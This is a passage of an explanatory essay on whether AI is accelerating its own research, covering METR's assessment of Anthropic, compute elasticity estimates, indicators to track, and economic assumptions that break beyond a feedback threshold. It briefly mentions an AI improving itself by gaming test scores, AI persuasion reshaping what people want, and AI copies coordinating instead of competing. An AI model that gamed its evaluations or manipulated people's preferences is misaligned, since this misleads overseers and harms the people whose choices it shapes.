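- Anthropic asks each new model to make a small AI training program run faster. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast. By April 2026, Mythos Preview made it 52 times as fast, while a skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.
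- Anthropic found 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, and asked its models what they would have done next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the work turned out, preferred the model's suggestion 51 percent of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64 percent for Mythos Preview.

These results are strong evidence that AI now does much of the engineering in AI research and is getting better at the rest. They are harder to turn into a number for the feedback product. A program that runs 52 times as fast doesn't make research 52 times as fast, because optimising code is only one part of research. The human had also chosen badly in the 129 moments, so 64 percent doesn't mean Claude has better judgement than the researchers. The change between models is more informative, since each model faced the same moments.

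Favaro and Clark expect human review to become the bottleneck if people can't review code as fast as AI writes it. AI could then write more and more code without adding much to research effort.

### Whether compute limits the speed-up

The second factor of the feedback product also depends on whether better thinking can make up for limited compute for experiments. A good researcher might learn from one well-designed experiment what a weaker researcher learns from ten. But some ideas work differently in large models than in small ones, and testing those takes a lot of compute however good the researcher is.

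The two opposite answers in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* come from data that Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu collected on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that period. If compute and researchers are good substitutes, companies should have responded by buying so much more compute that its share of their spending rose, and it did. The resulting elasticity of substitution is 2.58.

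The other version measures compute by the number of near-frontier experiments it can run. Frontier models grew so quickly that each experiment became more expensive relative to wages, even though each operation became cheaper. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on experiments, which suggests that researchers' labor could not replace them. The estimated elasticity of substitution is −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

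Suppose thinking and compute start out equally important, and AI multiplies the amount of thinking by ten while compute stays the same. With an elasticity of 2.58, research effort rises 4.6-fold. With an elasticity of zero, it doesn't rise at all. That makes the second factor zero, so the loop through AI capability contributes nothing to acceleration.

Neither estimate is reliable. Both rest on 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that OpenAI used 90 percent of its 2024 research and development compute on experiments and 10 percent on final training runs. The two figures may be based on different definitions of research, but Whitfill and Wu warn that their second estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio of research to training compute changed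 over time.

### Evidence since the calibration

The best newer evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR's team spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. The team concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. They were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI assistance. They also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

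The doubling is uncertain. METR's estimates of the speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how it analysed the tests, and the estimate fell to 1.4 when the analysis included other companies' models. Much of the evidence for a doubling comes from unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump when Mythos appeared and no other change in pace. In *dprkay's Shortform*, the commenter dprkay (2026) fitted the data fairly well with a jump followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before.

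Outsiders can't check the 80 percent either, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Progress has also accelerated before without much help from AI. According to Epoch AI, growth in the best ECI score sped up by 90 percent in April 2024, before coding agents were widely used. That was roughly when companies began to develop reasoning models and use more reinforcement learning (training in which a model practises tasks and gets feedback). So even if the pace of progress doubles, that is not enough to show that AI caused it.

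If METR is right about the cause, AI must be speeding up Anthropic's researchers far more than twofold. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who did not work on the assessment, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Suppose training compute and better algorithms each used to contribute one unit of progress in capability a year. If total progress doubles to four units and compute still contributes one, algorithms must contribute three, so they are improving three times as fast. If researchers' work and compute for experiments matter equally to finding algorithms, the work must increase by the square of three, or ninefold. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra gets a range of four to nine times, then raises her estimate to about ten because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner.

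Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelvefold from the newest internal models, which is close to Cotra's figure. In September's calibration, a twelvefold speed-up would have put the feedback product at 1, but only if it came from a 16-point gain in capability. The newest models are presumably well ahead of Opus 4.8, so the speed-up is spread over more than 16 points and the average effect of each point is smaller. The effect of recent gains can be estimated from the increase since March, when the reported speed-up was fourfold. That increase would put the feedback product above 1 if capability rose by less than about seven points in between. Both figures are self-reports, and the later one is informal, so this comparison shows how to use better data once they exist and is not evidence that Anthropic has crossed the boundary.

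METR's result also gives a rough estimate of the total elasticity. If algorithms began to improve 2.5 times as fast while efficiency rose tenfold, the total elasticity would have averaged $1+\ln 2.5/\ln 10$, or about 1.4, had staff and compute stayed constant. But staff and compute kept growing, and employees were still getting a one-time boost from learning to use AI, so the true value could be above or below 1. Even so, this evidence makes AI research considerably more likely to be near or past its boundary than September's 0.56 suggests.

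Anthropic's threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress" is different from this boundary. As Cotra describes it, the threshold is met when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI automating research is a plausible cause. Cotra thinks this has already happened. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, writes that Anthropic told the public in August that the speed-up was "not yet by a factor of 2", while METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the company's private report. Progress could cross Anthropic's threshold without being self-sustaining if it doubled and then continued steadily at the new rate.

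OpenAI's published figures for pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text, look even more dramatic. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's logarithmic measure of loss has fallen about seven times as fast since February 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025. But a commenter, gw (2026), suggests in *gw's Shortform* that this could have happened without help from AI, because OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated human research at once.

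Loss is also an incomplete measure of capability because it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, as Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, mostly because o3 had more reinforcement learning, according to Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026). Broader capability indices also don't show the break that appears in OpenAI's loss data, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). A sevenfold acceleration in loss therefore doesn't imply an equal acceleration in AI's usefulness for research.

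### What to track

No single indicator can show that AI research has crossed the boundary, because each one can also move for other reasons.

| Indicator | Sign of getting closer | Other possible causes | Who has the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gains in algorithmic efficiency at constant training compute | They speed up while staff and compute grow no faster | A lucky breakthrough | Laboratories |
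| Extra research effort per ECI point | It rises towards 15 percent, or less if the return to research is above 1 | Staff learning to use existing models | Laboratories |
| Share of research spending that goes on running AI | It grows quickly from a substantial level | Cheap chips or wasteful use | Laboratories |
| Time from one generation of models to the next | It keeps getting shorter | More frequent but smaller releases | Partly public |
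| Growth in capability, including unreleased models | It speeds up repeatedly | More compute, or a new training method | Partly public |
| Price of renting AI chips | It rises even though supply is growing | More customers | Public |

Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, suggests watching the price of chips along with test scores, revenue and researchers' productivity. Chip prices are a useful measure because better algorithms let each chip do more valuable work, so companies will pay more for it.

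The tests also need checking. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities relevant to AI R&D are also getting harder to measure. An AI that improves itself by maximising test scores might get much better at the tests than at anything else. Reed (2026) notes in *The Goodhart Singularity* that software maintainers would reject almost half of the AI-written fixes that automatic graders accept on one popular programming test. Economists who care about broad capabilities should therefore also track results that customers or outside experts judge.

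AI companies hold the most useful data. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish the training compute of models released since 2024, their research spending on staff, experiments and running AI, and the share of technical advances that AI produced. Davidson adds to this list the results of training new algorithms at the previous year's scale. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), by Alan Chan and colleagues, also discusses which metrics to collect. Companies could release most of these figures without explaining how their algorithms work, though Anthropic justified its redactions by citing the risk that the information would help other developers speed up.

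Surveys would be more informative if they asked different questions. METR recommends asking managers how much more valuable their teams' work has become, instead of asking individuals how much faster they work. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both. If the answers were 5 percent, 5 percent and 60 percent, adding either one alone would help little, and a compute bottleneck would be likely.

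A company could measure the second factor directly by giving a new model to randomly chosen research teams while the others kept the old one. If the new model scored one point higher and its teams made 15 percent more research progress with the same staff and compute, Cunningham and colleagues' calibration would put the company at the boundary. Such trials get harder as AI improves, because teams give up more by working without the best model. METR (2026) ran into a related problem in its own trials, where low compliance made fair comparisons difficult, and suggests shorter, more intensive experiments and possibly higher pay for participants.

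## What fails beyond the boundary and how to respond

When AI progress becomes self-sustaining, a no-explosion model's growth forecast fails first. But the model usually also assumes other things that seemed safe in a slowly changing economy, such as that workers have time to retrain. Some of these assumptions fail because change is too fast, but adding self-improvement to the equations does not fix the ones that fail once AI is capable enough, even if reaching that point takes decades.

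| Assumption | What breaks it | Speed or capability? | Conclusions that fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed parameters | AI takes over the work that the estimates describe | Capability, though speed makes new estimates go out of date | Growth rates and dates |
| Time to adjust | Automation outpaces retraining, construction and lawmaking | Speed | Wages after workers have moved to new jobs |
| Secure property rights | Enforcers understand less than the systems they supervise | Capability | Owners of capital share in the boom |
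| Stable preferences | AI can change what people want | Capability | People who consume more are better off |
| Humans as the only consumers | AI systems, or organisations that AI runs, keep and spend income | Capability, and what the law allows | A larger economy means more for people |
| Countable, separate agents | AI systems copy themselves, merge and coordinate | Capability | Competitive prices and modest agency rents |

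### How each assumption fails

The Lucas critique gives a reason to expect parameters to change when AI replaces human researchers. Sytsma (2025), in the RAND report *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, shows how much a small change could matter in one parameter, which describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. Sytsma sets it at 0.45 from historical data, then lets it move by up to 0.03 in either direction as AI takes over research. In the simulations, a shift of 0.01 changes autonomous AI's contribution to annual growth by nearly one percentage point, and by up to three points near the ends of the range. No study of human researchers could estimate the value for AI that precisely.

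The assumption that depends most on speed is that the economy has time to adjust. Suppose a worker who loses her job needs two years to retrain, and machines take over half of the remaining human jobs every ten years. By the time she finishes, machines will have taken 13 percent of the jobs that remained when she started. If they take over half of the remaining jobs every year, they will have taken 75 percent. A model in which displaced workers move freely to other tasks gives a reasonable estimate of wages in the first case but not in the second. Other adjustments, such as building power stations and passing laws, also take years.

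Most growth models assume that property is secure. In practice, owning shares or land usually depends on a company or government keeping a record of it and a state being willing and able to enforce that record. Hanson's household with a constant share of the world's capital gets rich only if this continues. An authority that no longer understands the systems it supervises may enforce ownership badly, even if it lost that understanding slowly. AI could also strengthen property rights by making monitoring cheaper, which makes it worthwhile to define and defend rights over more things. The overall effect of AI on property rights is therefore uncertain, and we can't use a model that assumes secure property to predict it.

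Economists usually treat what people want as given, which is reasonable when buyers and sellers have similar abilities. A five-year-old's parents, however, can change many of her wishes by explaining consequences or showing her something new, and she will probably share their religion. The law protects children from some kinds of influence because their choices are a poor guide to their interests. If AI's advantage over adults in persuasion became as large as adults' advantage over children, people might choose to buy more and more without being better off, even though the model's figures for output could still be right.

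Models that assume only humans consume can be wrong about who benefits from growth. A philanthropist might set up a foundation to advance science, put AI in charge, and let it keep and reinvest everything it earns. If organisations like this come to receive 95 percent of income while the economy grows tenfold, everyone else's total income halves, even though every AI has done what it was asked and GDP has grown as the model predicted.

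Models of markets also need to count the participants, which is hard if copies of one AI might coordinate instead of competing. Counting researchers raises the same problem. *rebooting the singularity*, a reply to sceptics by Tom Davidson and a co-author, treats a larger number of AI researchers much like a larger human workforce. A reader objected in the comments that AI researchers would be identical clones. The co-author answered that clones can learn different things, and that a company that keeps hiring people eventually has to accept weaker ones. The reader replied that clones of one engineer would still share all her blind spots. Either the advantages of clones or their shared blind spots could matter more, so the number of copies alone doesn't determine how much research they do.

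### Workers that a factory can make

Byrnes (2025), in *Four ways Econ makes people dumber re*, argues that the words "labour" and "capital" mislead economists about artificial general intelligence (AGI), because each carries "a bundle of unspoken assumptions and intuitions". By AGI he means chips, algorithms, electricity and perhaps remotely operated robots that can found companies, do research and learn new skills on their own. Companies can manufacture and own capital, but capital such as a tractor can't find new uses for itself. People can find new jobs, but their number grows slowly. AGI would combine the adaptability of labour with the growth potential of capital.

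*Applying traditional economic thinking to AGI* illustrates the difficulty using two principles with a lot of historical support. The first is that a larger population does not make labour less valuable in the long run, because people find new productive things to do. The second is that higher demand for a product eventually makes it cheaper, because producers gain experience.

Suppose an AI worker earns 50 dollars an hour and costs 10, so companies build more of them. The first principle implies that the new workers find useful things to do and still earn about 50 dollars. The second implies that building more of them cuts the cost to, say, 5 dollars. Building AI workers is then more profitable, so companies build even more, and no stable price stops them. Anyone who expects an ordinary outcome has to say which principle fails for AI. If useful work runs out, pay falls to the cost of running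 the AI. If costs stop falling, something such as electricity must be in short supply, and designers must have failed to reduce its use.

Byrnes's criticism applies more to a habit of thought than to economics itself. Restrepo adds compute and human labour together in his long-run equation for output, which treats AI as something people can both accumulate and employ. He used standard economic tools and still concluded that labour's share of income goes to zero.

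### Comparative advantage when workers can be copied

Some economists argue that people will always have valuable work because of comparative advantage. According to this theorem, two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything, as long as the stronger party specialises in the work where its advantage is greatest and the weaker party in the work where its disadvantage is smallest. The following example uses invented numbers.

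| | Designs per hour | Letters per hour |
|---|---|---|
| AI worker | 100 | 1,000 |
| Person | 1 | 50 |

The AI is better at both jobs, but it is 100 times as fast at designs and only 20 times as fast at letters, so the person has a comparative advantage in letters and should write those. Suppose first that the number of AI workers is fixed and that designs sell for 20 dollars each. An AI can earn 2,000 dollars an hour from designs, so using it to write letters is worthwhile only if they sell for at least 2 dollars each. If people can't meet the demand for letters alone, letters will sell for 2 dollars, and a person will earn 100 dollars an hour writing them, compared with 20 from designs.

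Now suppose that anyone can start another copy of the AI for 1 dollar an hour. Competition pushes the price of a design down to 1 cent and the price of a letter down to a tenth of a cent. The person earns 5 cents an hour writing letters and would earn 1 cent an hour making designs. She still has a comparative advantage in letters, so the theorem still holds, but she now earns 100 dollars for a year of 2,000 hours.

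The AI's opportunity cost, the value of what it gives up by doing one job instead of another, has fallen. When AI workers were scarce, an hour spent on letters meant giving up 2,000 dollars' worth of designs. Now another copy can make those designs for a dollar.

Letters and designs have become cheaper too, so her wage buys as many letters as before. Whether she can live on it depends on the price of food and housing, which require land and energy. If a day's food costs 5 dollars, she has to work 100 hours to pay for it. AI could make food cheaper, or more expensive if data centres and robot factories compete for the same land and electricity. That competition would also undermine Restrepo's argument that a zone without AGI protects wages.

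Small frictions can remove even the 5 cents. If an AI has to spend three minutes of every hour explaining the work to her and checking it, that time also costs 5 cents, and nobody gains by hiring her.

Wages can fall in this way without AI improving itself, but the pace of improvement affects how long people have to prepare. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), estimates that better chips and algorithms cut the compute cost of a fixed AI workload at least fourfold a year. In the example, an AI that cost 200 dollars an hour would limit the person's wage to 10 dollars. At that rate, the limit would fall to 5 cents in less than four years.

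### Which conclusions survive

Critics who list doubtful assumptions often don't show that a particular model's conclusion depends on them. The prediction that AI will greatly raise GDP doesn't depend on people being the only consumers, since machines that buy things also add to demand. The prediction that labour's share of income will fall doesn't depend on it either. A model that makes only these two predictions may need only a note that it assumes AI does what its owners want and that courts and markets survive.

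This defence works well for predictions about totals, but less well for predictions about who gets what. AI systems could invest for human owners, even if they understood the investments far better than the owners did, provided they handed over the profits. But the science foundation in the earlier example also follows its founder's instructions, and hands over nothing. A model of inequality therefore has to state whose instructions the AI follows and who receives the income.

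Economists can also reply that they have dealt with constant change for decades. Supply and demand can balance at today's price even if both will be different tomorrow, and growth theory describes economies that keep changing. In Hanson's model, markets balance at every moment while output grows by 45 percent a year. Economic reasoning can therefore still be useful during rapid growth, but conclusions about where an economy will settle are less reliable if conditions change before it gets there.

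Some conclusions could survive even an intelligence explosion, because intelligence isn't the only thing production needs. Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, published by the Brookings Institution, divide the economy into physical work and intelligence work, which anyone could do remotely. Surgery and classroom teaching count as physical, although both take a lot of thought. Output is

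$$Y = \left[\tau P^{\rho} + (1-\tau) I^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}$$

where $P$ is physical production, $I$ is intelligence production and $\tau$ is the weight on the physical part. The exponent $\rho$ sets how easily one can replace the other, and the elasticity of substitution is $1/(1-\rho)$. The next table applies this formula with equal weights and physical production fixed at 1.

| Intelligence production | Output if the elasticity is 0.5 | Output if the elasticity is 2 |
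|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 30 |
| Unlimited | 2 | Unlimited |

Kording and Marinescu assume that the elasticity of substitution between intelligence and physical inputs is below 1, borrowing an estimate of how easily capital replaces labour in manufacturing. With an elasticity of 0.5, unlimited intelligence only doubles output, because physical inputs limit production. Their model includes algorithmic improvements in the supply of AI, so this ceiling applies even if AI improves itself explosively.

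In their baseline simulation, the supply of AI is fixed while the share of intelligence tasks it can do rises. Wages first rise, because output grows, and then fall as people crowd into physical work. If the supply of AI instead doubles every six months, wages rise throughout, levelling off after AI has taken over all intelligence work. Faster growth in AI helps workers in this model because it makes their physical work more productive. Hanson's model gives the opposite result because its machines can do the physical work too.

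Kording and Marinescu cite several kinds of evidence for a ceiling. Cognitive ability is slightly lower among the top few percent of earners than just below them. Information technology never added more than about one percentage point a year to growth. Danish workers who used chatbots saved about 3 percent of their time, and a 2024 survey found savings of 1.4 percent across the whole American workforce. This evidence is consistent with a ceiling but doesn't show where it is. Differences between people are weak evidence about minds far outside the human range, and the chatbot studies measure weaker AI that workers used for a small part of the day. Kording and Marinescu also cite evidence that patents in computing and electronics have become more innovative since the 1980s, so the returns to intelligence might diminish less in AI research than elsewhere.

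The most important question is whether physical production would stay scarce. Kording and Marinescu treat physical production as almost fixed compared with AI. American capital input grew by 3.4 percent a year from 1987 to 2024, and industrial robots took 30 years to fall in price from over 100,000 dollars to about 20,000. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 and equal weights, output can't exceed twice physical production. But if AI helped the stock of robots and factories grow by 30 percent a year, that ceiling would rise at the same rate. So their argument supports the conclusion that software alone can't make output explode, but not that output will grow slowly.

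### State the domain and an expiry condition

The easiest response to a doubtful assumption is to state where the model applies and when to stop using it. This works well for short forecasts. An economist predicting wages for the next two years could state that the forecast assumes AI isn't greatly accelerating its own development. The economist could add that users should stop using the forecast if algorithmic efficiency rises more than fourfold in any 12 months without faster growth in researchers or compute.

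In the earlier simulation, with a total elasticity of 1.2, an alarm set at a fourfold rise in efficiency over the previous 12 months would go off after about a year and a half. At that point, a forecast that assumed a steady tripling would still be too low by less than a factor of two. An alarm set at fivefold would go off near the two-year point, when the forecast is already wrong by a factor of two. A lower threshold gives more warning but also more false alarms, because published estimates of algorithmic progress already differ widely. The forecast also needs a fixed end date in case nobody can check the condition, since AI companies hold the best data.

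The more conditions a conclusion depends on, the less likely it is that all of them hold. If each of the six assumptions in this section's first table had a 90 percent chance of holding, independently of the others, the chance that all six held would be only 53 percent. A forecast of next year's wages might need just two of them, and the chance that both held would be 81 percent. The economist should therefore list, for each conclusion, only the conditions it needs.

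Economists can also state a model's domain and then ignore it. One might admit in a paper that the model leaves out ownership, persuasion and AI consumers, then recommend policies in a newspaper as if it had included them. A narrow model can be valuable, but a forecast or policy recommendation has to account for anything that could reverse its conclusion. A forecast of who will be rich in 2050 has to include politics and law, and no single model covers all the relevant factors.

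### Add the feedback, then look for the missing limit

Someone who needs to know what happens beyond the boundary has to include self-improvement in the model, but the results then depend heavily on numbers nobody knows well. In the earlier simulation, increasing the total elasticity from 0.8 to 1.2 raised efficiency after four years from 23 to 38,000. The model may also produce infinite output, as happens within six years in the simulation by Davidson and colleagues.

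No real economy can produce an infinite amount of anything, so an infinity in the results means the model lacks some constraint. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) describes a model from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, rises a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. The roughly three days between a thousandfold and infinity are too short for even one more round of improvement, so the equation must stop describing reality before month 18.

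Thorstad also cites a 1960 paper whose model had world population reaching infinity in 2026. Population had been growing faster and faster, rising from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. But people began to have fewer children, which the model didn't allow for, and population in 2026 is a little over 8 billion. Thorstad argues that evidence of accelerating growth today doesn't show that growth will keep accelerating through many more multiplications. He thinks anyone who predicts this needs unusually strong evidence, because ideas get harder to find, a single bottleneck can slow the whole process, and energy and materials are finite.

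Genewein and colleagues agree that growth in finite systems usually follows an S-curve, slowing long before it becomes infinite. They add that nobody knows where the slowdown would begin for AI research, and they pair each possible obstacle with something that might overcome it. Training data could run out, for instance, but AI could generate more through simulation and practice. Evaluation is another obstacle, because an AI can't reliably improve itself unless something can tell improvements from mistakes, and people may be unable to judge work better than their own. AI could help with the judging, but how to do this reliably for general abilities is an open problem.

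A calculation by Genewein and colleagues weakens Thorstad's argument about ideas. Keeping up Moore's law takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. They estimate that effective compute, which combines the amount of hardware with the efficiency of algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. At that rate, if AI could do the research, companies could run 18 times as many AI researchers after about 15 months. Genewein and colleagues note that this applies only to the thinking, since the AI researchers would still have to wait for experiments.

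This original calculation adds a limit to the earlier simulation with a total elasticity of 1.2, to show how much difference a limit makes. Efficiency can never exceed 1,000 times its starting level, and progress slows in proportion to how much of that room is already used.

| Time | Steady tripling | Self-improvement without a limit | Self-improvement with a limit of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 9 | 18 | 18 |
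| 3 years | 27 | 217 | 170 |
| 4 years | 81 | 38,000 | 900 |
| 5 years | 243 | Already infinite | 999 |

The model without a limit is badly wrong after four years, but until then it is much closer to the truth than steady tripling. It predicts when efficiency reaches 100 to within about 17 days, whereas steady tripling is almost a year and a half late. An explosive model can therefore be useful up to its boundary, and showing that growth must eventually stop doesn't show that it will stop soon.

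The same distinction matters in Davidson and his co-author's reply to the sceptics. *Rebooting the singularity* separates a weak version of the singularity hypothesis from a strong one, and argues that the weak version is much easier to defend and nearly as worrying for AI safety. Thorstad's arguments are stronger against growth that continues through many orders of magnitude than against a burst that makes AI a hundred times as efficient and then ends.

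### Bracket the answer between two models

Someone who has to decide before economists agree on a model can compare two extreme ones. Sytsma does this for advanced economies from 2025 to 2045. In Tool World, AI only assists people, making each researcher 10 to 90 percent more productive. In Agent World, AI systems can replace workers and researchers entirely, and each system does the work of one to ten people in production. Sytsma ran 1,000 simulations with different values for the uncertain parameters.

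| | Tool World | Agent World |
|---|---|---|
| Average growth per year | 2.0% | 5.8% |
| Median growth per year | 2.0% | 4.6% |
| Average GDP in 2045, relative to Tool World | 1 | 3.55 |

In about 2 percent of the simulations, Tool World grew slightly faster, because Agent World had too little compute and its AI workers were inefficient. In a few others, Agent World's GDP ended up several orders of magnitude larger than Tool World's. The amount of compute needed to run one AI worker mattered most, and Sytsma's highest value for it is a thousand times the lowest.

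The comparison can help with a decision even though neither world is a forecast. Sytsma calculates that the safety and other benefits of Tool World would have to be worth between 1.2 and 2.8 years of current GDP to make up for the lost growth, depending on how much society dislikes risk. Someone who thinks Agent World carries a serious chance of human extinction could easily value safety at more than that. But the calculation stops in 2045, and when Sytsma continues it indefinitely, the figure rises to between 2.4 and 7.7 years of GDP.

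The two worlds that form the bracket both leave out unrest, conflict between countries and the struggle over who owns the AI, so comparing them can't reveal errors from those omissions. Agent World also assumes that developers have made AI safe. Sytsma states this assumption and, because of it, treats the result as an upper bound on the economic benefits.

Agent World is not an upper bound on self-improvement, though, because its AI researchers never design better chips or algorithms for AI. They improve the technology of production, which raises output and funds more compute. The price of compute falls by 15 percent a year whatever they discover, which makes it 26 times cheaper after 20 years. In Sytsma's formula, cheaper compute also lets each unit run up to 26 times as many AI workers. The cost of an AI worker therefore falls by a factor of at most about 670 by 2045. At the fourfold yearly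 fall that Genewein and colleagues estimate, the same drop would take less than five years. An economist who wanted to bracket the effect of self-improvement would need a third model, in which AI research makes AI cheaper or better up to some limit.

A wide bracket matters more for some decisions than for others. A government deciding whether to require AI companies to report their research spending might find the requirement worthwhile at both ends, because it costs little and the data would help show which end is closer to the truth. Deciding how much to promise future pensioners is harder. An economy that grows by 2 percent a year is 1.5 times as large after 20 years, while one that grows by 5.8 percent is 3.1 times as large. The government could promise what the smaller economy can afford and write into law how pensions will rise if growth is faster. It would then not have to choose a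 model now, but today's pensioners may miss out on income that the country could have afforded.
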